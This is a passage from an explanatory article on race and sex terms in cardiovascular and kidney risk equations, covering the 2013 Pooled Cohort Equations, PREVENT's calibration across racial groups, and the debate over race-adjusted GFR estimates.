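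The "People" column counts everyone in the updated data, and C is the C-index. The slope here relates observed event rates to predicted ones, so a value below 1 means the equation predicts too many events. It isn't the recalibration slope on the log-odds scale.

The 2013 equations overestimated risk most for Black women and Black men, the two groups with the least data. Overfitting is one possible reason, but heart disease had become less common, so outdated data would also make predictions too high. The refitted separate models underestimated risk overall and ranked patients about as well as the penalized models. Penalization improved calibration, but the gain in ranking came almost entirely from the newer data.

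The evidence for overfitting is stronger in the extreme estimates. Under the 2013 equations, 1 in 29 eligible Black adults had an extreme estimate that was also on the other side of the 7.5% cut-off from the estimate they would get if they were White. This fell to 1 in 71 with four models fitted to newer data, and to fewer than 1 in 100 with the penalized models. Newer data account for more than half of the total drop. The penalized models also used logistic regression instead of a survival model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking the race-specific slopes.

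Some slope differences remained despite the penalty. In the men's equation, the slope on the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol is 0.19 for White men and 0.08 for Black men. In the women's equation, it is 0.15 for White women and 0.22 for Black women. The flatter slope for Black men may therefore be real, though far less extreme than in the 2013 equations. These data don't show whether it comes from biology, treatment or how the studies recruited people.

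#### Identical risk factors, different estimates

Vasan and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Differences in estimates for 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease*, examined where the 2013 equations for Black and White people of the same sex give different risk estimates. They ran a grid of 51,840 combinations of risk factors through both equations and discarded combinations with risks below 1% or above 30%.

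| | Combinations | Only the Black estimate is above 7.5% | Only the White estimate is above 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30,565 | 6,357 | 391 |
| Women | 29,515 | 6,543 | 318 |

The largest ratio between the Black and White risk estimates is for a woman of 40 with diabetes, cholesterol of 130, HDL of 40 and a blood pressure of 180 despite treatment. Her estimated risk is 29.0% if she is Black and 2.3% if she is White. The difference comes from the slope for treated blood pressure, which is 5.6 at age 40 and 3.0 at age 60 in the Black women's equation but 2.0 at every age in the White women's equation. Few participants can have resembled this patient, so her estimate is extrapolated from older women and women with lower blood pressure.

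A grid counts unusual combinations as heavily as common ones, so its totals are a poor guide to real patients. Vasan and van den Heuvel therefore also used 550 participants from a 2017–18 national survey. Among them, 19 of the 82 Black women and 12 of the 132 Black men were above the cut-off by their own equation but below it by the White one. That is about 14% of the Black participants. Yadlowsky and colleagues' figure of 1 in 29 is much lower, mainly because it counts only people with extreme estimates.

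Vasan and van den Heuvel call the differences biologically implausible, which is convincing for a thirteenfold ratio. But their study only compares the equations' predictions with each other, and showing which equation is closer to the true risk would take data on outcomes such as heart attacks. Two people with the same recorded risk factors can have different true risks, for instance because one has had high blood pressure for longer. The gap between the equations is also modest for most patients. Among the survey participants whose estimates fell on opposite sides of the cut-off, the median gap was 3.8 points for Black women and 2.1 for Black men.

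### PREVENT

The American Heart Association presented a replacement, PREVENT, in a statement by Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*. The developers used records of about 3.3 million adults aged 30 to 79. PREVENT adds kidney function to the usual risk factors, predicts heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes, and leaves out race. Women and men have separate logistic regressions, and both contain products of age and the main risk factors. For diabetes, the women's log-odds include

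$$0.867 - 0.271 \times \frac{\text{age} - 55}{10}$$

| | Odds ratio for diabetes at 45 | Odds ratio for diabetes at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Men | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The slopes differ much more between ages than between the sexes. One coefficient per risk factor captures how its slope changes with age, whereas separate models for age bands would need a full set of slopes for each band, and their predictions would jump at every boundary. Separate models for women and men lose little accuracy because, by the break-even rule, slope differences as small as 0.01 are worth fitting in groups of more than a million people.

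Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found that PREVENT ranked people by risk more accurately and was better calibrated than the older Pooled Cohort Equations when predicting deaths in a nationally representative sample. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, followed 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, and found that PREVENT's equations for heart attack and stroke performed better than the older ones overall and in the racial and ethnic groups.

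Beating the old equations in every group doesn't make the new ones well calibrated in every group. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (2026) gives the mean calibration, a ratio that compares average predicted with average observed risk and is 1 when they match:

| Group | People | Mean calibration | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.764 |
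| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.757 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.773 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 0.806 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 0.760 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 0.748 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 1.08 | 0.761 |

PREVENT ranks people about equally well in most of these groups, but its average errors for White and Asian patients go in opposite directions, so no common intercept can be right for both. A separate intercept for Asian patients would reduce their average error but would not remove the spread from 1.06 to 1.39 among the subgroups. Mean calibration measures only average error, so it can't show whether any group also needs its own slopes. Asian people made up only 3% of the original data, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (2026), and had little influence on the shared weights.

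These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of leaving out race, because PREVENT differs from the Pooled Cohort Equations in its data, features, outcome and statistical model. Measuring that effect would require two versions fitted to the same records, one with race and one without.

The 2025 US blood pressure guideline recommends medication for adults with stage 1 hypertension (130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic) if the PREVENT equations put their ten-year cardiovascular risk at 7.5% or more. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* still advises checking the equations' accuracy in the local population, because it may vary between populations.

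### The dispute over race terms

All three sets of equations keep sex as a variable, and the dispute is almost entirely about race. In 2020, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones reviewed race adjustments across medicine in *Hidden in Plain Sight* and argued that many of them could steer care away from Black patients. For example, US patients begin to collect waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 20 under the 2009 equation would have had an estimate of 17 without the race constant, and would have reached the threshold earlier.

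Vasan and van den Heuvel also object to race terms because they regard race as a stand-in for racism, poverty and poor access to care. They want equations to include those causes, which doctors and governments can act on, and fear that a race term makes social differences look biological. But dropping race doesn't add those causes to the model if the data lack them. PREVENT offers a partial substitute for them, an optional index of social deprivation based on where the patient lives.

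Defenders of race terms argue that they make estimates more accurate. The review *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) describes a study by Hsu and colleagues in which creatinine equations without race had larger bias and poorer accuracy. The misclassification persisted after they adjusted for other influences on creatinine. An estimate that is too low can also harm patients, because doctors may withhold drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys or give too small a dose. Zink and colleagues compared colorectal cancer models using data in which White patients' family histories were better recorded, and these models also predicted better for Black participants when they included race.

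Whether an error helps or harms therefore depends on the decision. With an estimate that is 7 units too low, a Black patient sees a kidney specialist sooner but may also miss out on a useful drug. Measuring gain by accuracy doesn't show which effect matters more.

Another response is that the choice about race terms changes few decisions that matter. Suppose a statin removes a quarter of a person's risk, and its burdens outweigh the benefit below a risk of 7.5%. The burdens are then equivalent to about 1.9 points of risk. If a wrong estimate keeps a person with a true risk of 9% off the drug, they miss a 2.25-point reduction in risk but avoid the burdens, for a net loss of about 0.4 points. A person at 20% would lose 3.1 points. Race terms mostly change decisions for people near the cut-off, who have the least to lose. This argument fits the median gaps of 2 to 4 points among Vasan and van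 den Heuvel's survey participants. It doesn't cover the extreme estimates from the 2013 equations, and for kidney disease even a small shift moved millions of people across a diagnostic threshold.

US and European institutions chose different kidney equations. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a US task force of two kidney organizations weighed accuracy, consequences for care, and how easily laboratories could adopt each option. The task force recommended that all US laboratories switch to the 2021 equation immediately. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, the European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation without the race constant because Black people are a smaller share of Europe's population. That choice gives non-Black patients the most accurate creatinine estimate and leaves Black patients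 with the largest error in the table above.

The paper introducing the 2021 equation and the one by Hsu and colleagues both describe cystatin C, a blood protein whose relation to filtration hardly differs by race, as promising. Adding it to creatinine brought the median error for Black participants close to zero without a race term and put more people of both groups in the right stage than any equation based on creatinine alone. Hospitals still need fast, affordable cystatin C tests before they can use it routinely.
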